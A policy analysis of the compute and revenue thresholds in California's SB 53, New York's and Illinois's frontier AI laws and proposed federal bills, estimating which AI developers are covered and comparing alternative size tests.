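Thinking Machines Lab, founded in 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, sells access to its first product, Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune open-weight models on the lab's computers. This falls well short of training a frontier model, at least while the models on offer are below the compute threshold. The lab also planned to train its own models and had enough money for a training run above 10^26 operations.

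Reflection AI set out to build an open-weight American rival to DeepSeek, and in October 2025 it planned to train a model on "tens of trillions of tokens". A model trained on 30 trillion tokens would have to use about 556 billion parameters per token to reach 10^26 operations. Recent open-weight models have generally used a tenth of that or less, so Reflection's first large model could easily stay below 10^26 operations.

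These labs also earn interest on their capital, but even if that interest counted as revenue, $3 billion at 4 percent would bring in only $120 million a year. Their investors are a bigger risk to their status below the threshold. Steptoe warns in *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* that a developer's affiliates could include major investors. Nvidia has invested in all three labs, and its revenue would put any of them far over the threshold, but there is no public evidence that it controls any of them.

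### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, based in Paris, may already have passed the revenue threshold this year. Its annualized revenue was about $400 million in early 2026, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, expected revenue above €1 billion by the end of the year. If he meant annualized revenue, the more modest reading, and that rate rose evenly through the year, Mistral's calendar-year revenue would be about $775 million, with the euro at $1.15. Mistral would then meet the revenue condition on January 1, 2027.

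Mistral would still need a frontier model. It said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. At the useful speed assumed for Microsoft's chips, those 3,000 chips would take about 2.6 years to perform 10^26 operations, which is longer than the H200 had been on sale when the model was released. If Mistral's sales forecast was right and it starts a large enough training run in 2027, it will go from having no duties to having the full set on the day the run starts.

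The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML bought about 11 percent of Mistral in 2025. If those shares carry ordinary votes, the stake is just large enough to raise a presumption of control under California's banking rule, though not under most other tests. Counting ASML's revenue, which is over €30 billion, would already have put Mistral above the threshold. A court probably wouldn't find that ASML controls Mistral based on an 11 percent stake alone.

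Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, is further away. Its annualized revenue was $240 million at the end of 2025 and, assuming even growth, would have to more than triple during 2026 for the calendar-year total to reach $500 million. Its 2025 model, Command A, has 111 billion parameters, so its training would have needed about 150 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

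### Chinese developers of open-weight models

Chinese developers often publish what outsiders need to estimate pretraining compute. The figures below come from applying the same rule of six operations per parameter per token to the companies' own descriptions of their models.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
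| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 percent |
| Qwen3-235B, Alibaba (April 2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5 percent |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot (January 2026) | 32 billion | About 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 6 percent |
| GLM-5, Z.ai (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7 percent |

The Kimi total includes the training run for an earlier model, Kimi K2, because Moonshot continued training from it and the state laws count both runs. None of the totals includes reinforcement learning, but even if including it doubled them, every model would be far below the threshold.

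The totals show how far these companies were from the threshold at the time, and they have released newer models since. If Z.ai's largest run tripled in size every year from February 2026, it would pass 10^26 around the summer of 2028. An unusually large run could pass it sooner.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, October 2025) uses DeepSeek to illustrate a weakness of the compute threshold. The law did not cover DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government tests had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

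Whether DeepSeek exceeds the revenue threshold depends on which companies' revenue counts. In March 2025 it calculated that a day's use would bring in $562,027 if it charged full price for all of it, or about $205 million a year. It said actual revenue was much lower because much of the use was free or discounted. But its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer, reportedly managed about $10 billion and returned about 57 percent in 2025. If the $10 billion was a year-end figure, the gains were about $3.6 billion, and a typical performance fee of 20 percent would be about $730 million. If High-Flyer is an affiliate, that rough estimate puts DeepSeek above the threshold, and only the size of its models keeps it out of the upper tier.

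Alibaba passes the revenue threshold without counting any affiliate's revenue, since its shopping sites and cloud business bring in more in two days than the law requires in a year. Its compute is less certain than the table suggests. Alibaba said that a larger model, Qwen3-Max, had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters it used per token. Training would have reached 10^26 operations only if that number were about 463 billion, which is implausibly high for a model of this design. Alibaba is still the most likely of the four Chinese developers to qualify as a large developer, because it only needs to train one bigger model and can easily pay for it.

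Moonshot and Z.ai would need both a bigger model and much more revenue to be covered. Z.ai is listed in Hong Kong, so its revenue is better documented. Moonshot is private, and press estimates of its annualized revenue in spring 2026 were in the low hundreds of millions of dollars at most.

### The estimate of five to eight companies

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that "approximately five to eight companies" fall under SB 53. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but gives no source for the range.

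The same article also wrongly states that no current model meets the compute threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. Outside estimates already put models from OpenAI and xAI above the threshold in 2025, and Llama 3.1, from 2024, was within a factor of three of it. If no model met the threshold, SB 53 would cover no companies. The Brookings range seems to be a count of rich companies known for AI, rather than of companies that meet both conditions.

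Other estimates from 2025 started with compute and were lower. *SB 53 FAQs* counted two developers, OpenAI and xAI, known to meet both conditions of the July draft. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counted three models, from developers including OpenAI and xAI.

These low counts include only models with enough public evidence to estimate their compute, so they are better read as minimums. Anthropic was missing from the two-company count but published an SB 53 framework within months. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI looks for large models partly by checking whether their test scores match those of models known to have used more than 10^25 operations. This method works less well as algorithms improve, as Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models suggests.

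Epoch AI's forecast of ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026 offers another rough check. Five to eight developers could have produced ten models, but only if most had trained one or two.

On the evidence here, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are very likely large developers, and Meta probably is too. Amazon and Microsoft could also qualify, as could Nvidia and ByteDance (TikTok's owner), which also train their own models and have far more than enough revenue. The total is therefore probably between four and nine, so "five to eight" is a reasonable guess, although the argument for it is poor.

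### How the laws reach foreign developers

A foreign headquarters doesn't exempt a developer from New York's act, which applies based on where a model is developed, deployed or operated. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the act as covering developers that make their models available in the state. If Alibaba trained a frontier model in China and sold access to customers in Manhattan, it would have the same duties as Google.

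SB 53 has no equivalent clause. California courts presume that state laws don't govern conduct entirely outside the state, but offering a model to Californians happens at least partly in California. Similarly, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling certain pork in the state, even if farmers had raised the pigs elsewhere.

A court also needs jurisdiction over the company. This is easy to establish for Cohere or Mistral, which have US offices and customers. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company over data it had collected from the plaintiff's device during a purchase in the state. A Chinese developer with paying Californian users would probably be in a similar position.

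The act is harder to apply to developers who release open weights. If a developer in Beijing uploads a frontier model to a public website, and an American cloud company downloads it and sells access in New York, the model is operating in New York, so the act covers it. But the developer may have no customers there and may have done nothing to target the state. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey courts had no jurisdiction over a British manufacturer whose machine had reached the state through an independent distributor. The developer could make much the same argument.

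Regulators can easily reach the cloud company, but it is only a host, not a frontier developer. New York officials might try to impose on it the daily fine for missing disclosure statements, because the text on Public.Law applies to anyone who "operates" a large frontier model. That would be an aggressive use of a provision aimed at large developers.

Even if the state had jurisdiction, a penalty case against a company in China would be slow. The state would normally have to serve the lawsuit through the Chinese government under an international convention, because China doesn't accept service by mail. It would then have to prove the group's revenue and the model's compute. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval, so the accounts and training logs might be unavailable. The state could estimate compute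 from published parameter and token counts, but a private group's revenue would be much harder to establish.

If the developer ignored the case, the state could win a default judgment, but collecting the money would be harder. Courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so the money would have to come from assets in the United States. Alibaba has data centers and customers there. DeepSeek has no known US assets of any size, and a state might spend more pursuing the company than the $1 million the state could recover for a violation.

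## Incentives at the threshold and proposed alternatives

A developer whose group earned $499 million last year has only the basic duties, but at $501 million it also needs a safety framework, registration in New York and Illinois and, from 2028, a yearly audit. According to Brookings, some observers call this a regulatory cliff and worry that companies will structure their businesses to stay below the revenue threshold, or stop training just short of 10^26 operations.

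### When staying below the line pays

Suppose complying costs a lab $5 million a year, and the lab makes 40 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If it is heading for revenue of $508 million, turning away $8 million of business loses $3.2 million in profit and saves $5 million. If it is heading for $520 million, holding back loses $8 million, so the lab does better to grow and comply. Staying below pays only when

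*m* × (*R* − $500 million) < *C*

where *R* is the revenue the lab would otherwise earn, *m* is its profit margin on extra sales and *C* is the yearly cost of the extra duties. With these figures, holding back pays up to $512.5 million. If compliance cost $20 million, it would pay up to $550 million.

A lab can also stay below the threshold without turning customers away, by delaying when service starts. A customer who pays $60 million a year adds $5 million to this year's revenue if the service starts on December 1, and nothing if it starts on January 1. Sending the bill later wouldn't help, because the lab records revenue as it provides the service.

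Rewriting a contract with a sales partner could reduce reported revenue by far more. In the earlier example, a lab reported $600 million as the principal but only $450 million as the cloud company's supplier. The lab would have to let the cloud company run the service and set the price, but it would receive the same $450 million either way. For a lab that doesn't mind losing that control, this is probably the cheapest way to stay under the threshold.

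A company has to give up more to avoid the threshold through the structure of a deal. Suppose a software company with $8 billion in revenue wants to buy a lab for $1 billion. The lab earned $60 million last year and doubles its revenue every year. If the software company took control, the lab would soon be a large frontier developer. If it made only a minority investment, the lab would stay in the lower tier for four more years, until its own revenue passed $500 million. The delay would save about $20 million in compliance costs, or 2 percent of the purchase price. A buyer that wants control is unlikely to give it up for 2 percent, but an investor that preferred a minority stake anyway gets the exemption without giving anything up.

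A wealthy company could also pay an exempt lab to train its model. This works only on a small scale, because the fees add to the lab's revenue. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. A lab that charged only that much could do three runs a year for $417 million, but a fourth would bring its revenue to $556 million, above the threshold. The company could keep the lab's fees lower by renting the chips itself and paying the lab only for its engineers, but that would strengthen the argument that the company initiated the training and is the frontier developer.

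The compute threshold is easier to avoid than the revenue threshold. A developer chooses the size of a training run in advance, and a run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations usually produces nearly the same model as one of 1.05 × 10^26. Staying below the compute threshold also removes the basic duties for that model, while staying below $500 million in revenue removes only the additional duties.

### France's 50-employee rules

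Nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to these laws, but economists have studied a similar threshold in French labor law. A French firm with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and send the government details of its employment contracts every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of those duties using tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The records cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and the main estimates use roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

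The number of firms normally falls with size according to a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. France has more firms with about 46 to 49 employees than this pattern implies and fewer just above that size, after which the straight line resumes at a lower level.

The economists used a model of a manager's decision to turn this shape into a cost. A manager of ability *α* who employs *n* workers at wage *w* produces *αf*(*n*), where *f* describes how output grows with the workforce. The firm's profit is

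*αf*(*n*) − *wn* with up to 49 workers, and

*αf*(*n*) − *τwn* − *F* with 50 or more.

Here *F* is a fixed cost of the regulations, and *τ* raises the cost of every worker. A manager whose ideal size is slightly above 49 earns more by stopping at 49, while a much better manager earns more by growing and paying the cost. A fixed cost alone would produce the bulge below 50 and the gap above it. The lower line among bigger firms shows that the regulations also add a cost for each worker, which the economists estimate is equal to a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

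They estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of French GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lose the most, and small firms gain because they pay lower wages and are exempt from the duties.

The bunching is much firmer evidence than the GDP figures. It is visible directly in the tax data, while the estimated GDP loss depends on the model and on an assumption, taken from other research, about how output grows with a firm's size. But the bunching is less sharp in records from payroll reports, possibly because they count workers differently. Some firms may also have stayed at 49 workers partly on paper, though Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold when they consider ways of evading the rules.

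### Why AI labs may respond differently

The French study makes it plausible that some companies would hold their revenue below $500 million. It is little help in estimating how many would, because a French manufacturer may stay near 50 employees for years, while an AI lab can pass through the range around $500 million within weeks.

In the earlier example, holding back pays only if revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $512.5 million. A company growing 10 percent a year has about a 26 percent chance of having a yearly total in that range as it passes the threshold. For a company whose revenue triples every year, the chance is about 2 percent. The faster-growing company also gains little by holding back, since its revenue would be far above the threshold the next year.

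Investors also give a lab a reason to keep growing. If they value it at 20 times its annual revenue, $10 million less in sales lowers its value by $200 million, forty times the assumed compliance cost. A French family firm that stops at 49 employees has no comparable loss.

The costs differ in kind too. Much of the French burden rises with each worker, so it keeps weighing on firms long after they pass 50. A safety framework and an audit cost roughly the same at $600 million as at $900 million. A mostly fixed cost should produce some bunching near the line but little drag on bigger developers. (The shares of the regulators' costs in New York and Illinois might rise with revenue, depending on how those states calculate them.)

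The French evidence may apply better to slow-growing companies outside the AI industry. A software firm with steady revenue of $510 million could avoid the full set of duties by shrinking a little, but not training a frontier model would be easier. Any effect of the law would then be a training run that never happened, which revenue data would not show. Bunching below the threshold would be hard to detect even among AI labs, because there are probably fewer than ten large frontier developers, while the French data covered 200,000 firms.

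### Spending on research or computing

If revenue is a poor test, lawmakers need a better one. Section 22757.14 of SB 53, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists criteria for judging the law's definitions. The Department of Technology must consider whether a person can tell "before beginning to train or deploy" a model that a definition applies. It must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that someone other than the developer can verify.

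*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes a test based on spending. Dean Ball is a policy writer who later worked in the White House science office and then joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar. Their sample clause covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The amount is an illustration, and they do not calculate it.

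Because the spending test counts what a developer "plans to spend", it can apply before the developer has any sales, while the revenue threshold depends on last year's sales. A new lab that raised $5 billion in March and budgeted $1.2 billion for research by December would have duties from March. Under the state laws, the same lab would have only the basic duties until it had customers, and those only if it trained a frontier model. The spending test therefore does very well at determining early which developers are covered, and it describes "well-resourced" developers better than revenue does.

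A test based on a planned budget is hard to verify because outsiders can't see a private company's budget, and the company can revise its plan. The sample clause doesn't settle what happens if the lab cuts its budget to $900 million in June. Companies could also dispute the definition of covered research, which includes work on models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning comparable to ordinary human thought. A company that builds translation software, for example, could argue about whether its research qualifies. As with Anthropic's spending test, a company could also relabel research as product engineering.

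As a variation, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest counting only spending on computing. Computing is easier to define than research. If a lab rents its chips, an outsider can also confirm the amount from the cloud company's invoices. At the prices assumed earlier, $500 million buys about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for several large training runs.

A company that owns its data centers has no invoices for rented computing, so it would have to estimate its costs from the price of chips, their useful life and the electricity they use. Google designs its own AI chips, so it may pay much less than a start-up for the same number of operations. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count the computing that serves customers. Counting it might put a lab with a popular chatbot and small training runs over the threshold. If lawmakers excluded it, a lab that uses the same chips for training and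 serving customers would have to divide their cost between the two.

Most of the training-cost tests that lawmakers dropped applied to a single model. A computing budget counts the whole company's spending for the year, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by training several cheaper models instead of one expensive one. It could still split the spending among subsidiaries.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such attempts and think courts could stop them using legal doctrines that disregard formal company boundaries. Courts sometimes hold shareholders liable for a company's debts ("piercing the veil"), combine related companies in a bankruptcy, or treat several firms as one employer. Banking regulators use tests of common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. This argument is more convincing for OpenAI or Google than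 for a new lab whose owners are private. An affiliate rule like the one in the state laws would be simpler, since it adds the subsidiaries' figures together without requiring proof of bad faith.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test would apply the heaviest duties to any developer whose model can do something dangerous, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon. It is the only one of these tests that measures danger directly, and it would cover a start-up with no revenue whose model was small but capable.

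The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, which officials could update as models improved. The EU's AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models rather than by a fixed number, although it uses compute as the basis for presuming that a model has them.

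The obvious problem with a capability threshold is that a developer may not know early enough whether the law covers it. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, but it can't be sure what the model will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer that learned it was covered only after testing the finished model would have trained that model without a safety framework, even though the framework is supposed to cover how the company protects the weights and handles risks from internal use.

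Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, a developer has a reason not to look for it. It could run fewer tests, or give the model less time and fewer tools during them. Independent testers could reduce this problem, but they would need access to the model before release, and the law would need some other threshold to determine which developers must provide that access.

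For these reasons, a capability test seems a poor replacement for either current threshold. It might work as an addition, for example by letting an official designate a dangerous model that other tests miss, as the European Commission can. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that clear evidence of highly dangerous abilities might justify regulation, but they advise caution because experts still disagree about what would count as evidence.

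### Regulating the company as a whole

Besides addressing how to measure size, Ball and Ramakrishnan's main proposal would apply the duties to everything a large AI developer does. Under SB 53, size decides which developers have the heaviest duties, but most of those duties cover only models above the compute threshold, even if the developer's most capable model falls below it.

Some risks don't come from any single model. A company may fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has one model that can act independently for long periods but has no useful knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. The two could be very dangerous together even if neither is alone. A law that applies to each model separately could fail to cover this risk, especially if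 one of the models is below the compute threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also make it less important to decide what counts as a new model. SB 53's transparency reports depend on that decision, which is hard to make because developers now update their models so often. They suggest that a covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. It would also report between those dates before any decision likely to substantially increase a model's abilities or risks.

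They compare this to banking and insurance, where American regulators often set requirements based on an institution's size. A lapse in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight, and they argue that an AI system's safety likewise depends on continuous monitoring.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a serious objection to the approach. If methods improve and dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, rules for the biggest companies will miss a growing part of the risk. They say they have no very good answer, but they think rules for the frontier would still be necessary and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure against misuse of AI. The same objection applies to the revenue threshold, which also puts the heaviest duties on big companies.

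In comments from April 2025, LawAI, a legal research institute, preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures to thresholds based on the developer. It also said officials should be able to update definitions quickly and easily. SB 53 combines two conditions in this way, but its definitions are slow to change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss a hybrid, which brings the two positions closer together. A company would qualify by training one model above 10^26 operations, perhaps with a minimum level of spending as well, and the duties would then cover all its risky activities. They call this a sensible intermediate step. It would also be a fairly small change to SB 53, since lawmakers could keep both current thresholds and extend the safety framework to every model of a large frontier developer.

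The table rates the tests against the criteria in section 22757.14.

| Test | Can a developer tell before training? | Is it simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total group revenue (current law) | Usually, once last year's books close | Fairly | Yes for listed companies, with difficulty for private ones | Change partner contracts or delay sales |
| AI research spending | Yes, from its budget | No, because "AI research" needs a definition | Partly, from accounts and tax filings | Relabel research as product work |
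| Computing spending | Yes, from its budget | Fairly, for rented chips | Partly, from cloud invoices | Use chips the company owns and assign their cost to other work |
| Capability tests | No | No | Only with access to the model | Test less thoroughly |
| One frontier model, then the whole company | Yes, from the planned run | Fairly | With difficulty, because training compute is often secret | Keep every run below 10^26 operations |

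Revenue does well on these criteria, which is the best argument for keeping it. Its main failure is missing developers with large budgets and few sales, which a spending test would catch. Lawmakers could use both tests and count a frontier developer as large if it exceeded either threshold. Changing partner contracts would then help a lab only if it also kept its spending down, which is hard to do while staying at the frontier.

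### California's yearly review

Any such change has to go through the Legislature. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", starting with a report due by January 1, 2027. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's listing of required reports, showed that none had been filed as of August 2026.

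The department collected public comments through an online form with a separate part for each definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department would review only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, and might publish all of them with the senders' names. That deadline came before Illinois enacted its law, before the main federal bill, and six months before Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models. The statute requires the department to assess "recent evidence", so the department can still consider the disclosure, but commenters could not have discussed it.

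The department must also consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. If Congress adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. A pending bill doesn't trigger this rule, but an enacted federal size test would become the starting point for California's next review.

The review changes nothing by itself. The Center for Data Innovation contrasts this with the EU, where the Commission can amend the thresholds itself and the law specifically mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation praises the two thresholds for giving the law a clear and narrow scope "for now", but says the definition of a frontier model could be improved.

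*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists several early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They include which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The report's summary describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence, in which companies disclose how they manage risk and public bodies check those disclosures. The department can use that purpose to assess the revenue threshold. A well-funded lab with an unusual model and no customers may have important evidence about risk, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish its risk assessments.

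More broadly, the report recommends strengthening the organizations that test AI systems, ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. The last recommendation is also relevant to size tests, because a lab that uses AI to do most of its research could work at the frontier with a small staff and, for a while, no product to sell.

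Some lawmakers already want to go further than a yearly recommendation. California's proposed Assure Act would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Federal bills

Congress has considered several size tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first released a broad draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which used the states' $500 million figure. On July 23, 2026, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the legislative text for one part of that draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day, with no further action listed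 by early September.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the states' compute threshold, but its size test is quite different. The bill text, *The FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a large developer as one with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in specified expenditures. A very large developer has revenues above $5 billion and expenditures of at least $10 billion. Developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

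PolicyRisk, a service that summarizes legislation, says the test counts spending on AI development, includes affiliates' spending, and looks back over 36 months. The longer period makes a developer's tier more stable than the single calendar year the states use. The summary leaves unclear whether a developer must spend $1 billion over the full 36 months or within one year of that period. The first reading requires an average of $333 million a year, so the second is three times as demanding.

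The next table shows how much depends on that reading, assuming that each developer has trained a frontier model and that its revenue and spending stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Large under the state laws? | Covered by a $1 billion spending test? | Large under the FRONTIER Act, yearly amounts? | Large under the FRONTIER Act, three-year totals? |
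|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist lab | $400 million | $900 million | No | No | No | Yes |
| Retailer | $2 billion | $300 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Start-up with some sales | $40 million | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Start-up with no sales | None | $1.5 billion | No | Yes | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act exempts the retailer on either reading, which addresses Chilson's complaint that the state test has nothing to do with AI. Because it adds up three years, it also covers the specialist lab. But a developer must meet both conditions, so the start-up with no sales is exempt however much it spends. Safe Superintelligence could stay out of the upper tiers as long as it keeps to its plan to sell nothing before it builds a superintelligence.

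A revenue threshold as low as $50 million is also easier to avoid. Under the earlier assumptions of a $5 million compliance cost and a 40 percent margin, a lab on course for revenue between $50 million and $62.5 million would earn more by staying below the threshold. If a lab's revenue triples every year, the chance that one of its yearly totals falls in that range is about 20 percent, compared with 2 percent for the equivalent range at the states' threshold. A lab with $1.5 billion to spend on research could stay below the threshold by delaying sales of its product. The bill would be harder to avoid if it covered developers that met either of its two conditions, or if lawmakers dropped the revenue condition for developers that spend more than $1 billion.

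Anthropic has circulated a competing bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Most of the duties in the three state laws concern these subjects, so the states' revenue threshold might matter much less if the bill passed. Anthropic has said that the bill's wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it will rewrite that wording.

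Safety advocates complained mainly that the draft would make dangerous models harder to block than under the FRONTIER Act, and that it set no standards for the evaluators. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected instead that a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was too low. He criticized it on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for a federal safety law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the threshold at about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models. He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would therefore have to pay for rules meant for the most advanced systems, and that richer rivals could absorb the cost more easily.

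Sacks would be right about a law with only a compute threshold, such as the EU's AI Act. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

But under the framework Anthropic published in June, a developer must also pass either a $500 million threshold for AI-derived revenue or a $1 billion threshold for research spending to be covered. A start-up that spent $14 million on a training run and sold $5 million of services would fall far below both. Anthropic's bill protects the small firms Sacks has in mind if it contains the same condition, but his objection holds if it doesn't.

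Even with the condition, the lower compute threshold would cover some companies much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Mistral's 3,000 chips could perform 10^25 operations in a little over three months, and its revenue may exceed $500 million this year. It probably has no duties under the state laws because its models are too small, but it could have the full set of duties under Anthropic's test. Sacks could fairly say that such a company competes with far richer ones, but he would have a harder time arguing that it can't afford a safety framework.

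His comparison with leading models is also doubtful, because Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10^27 is a poor guide to how much compute a leading model needs. A lower compute threshold combined with a size test would cover more of the strongest models and still exempt a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget.
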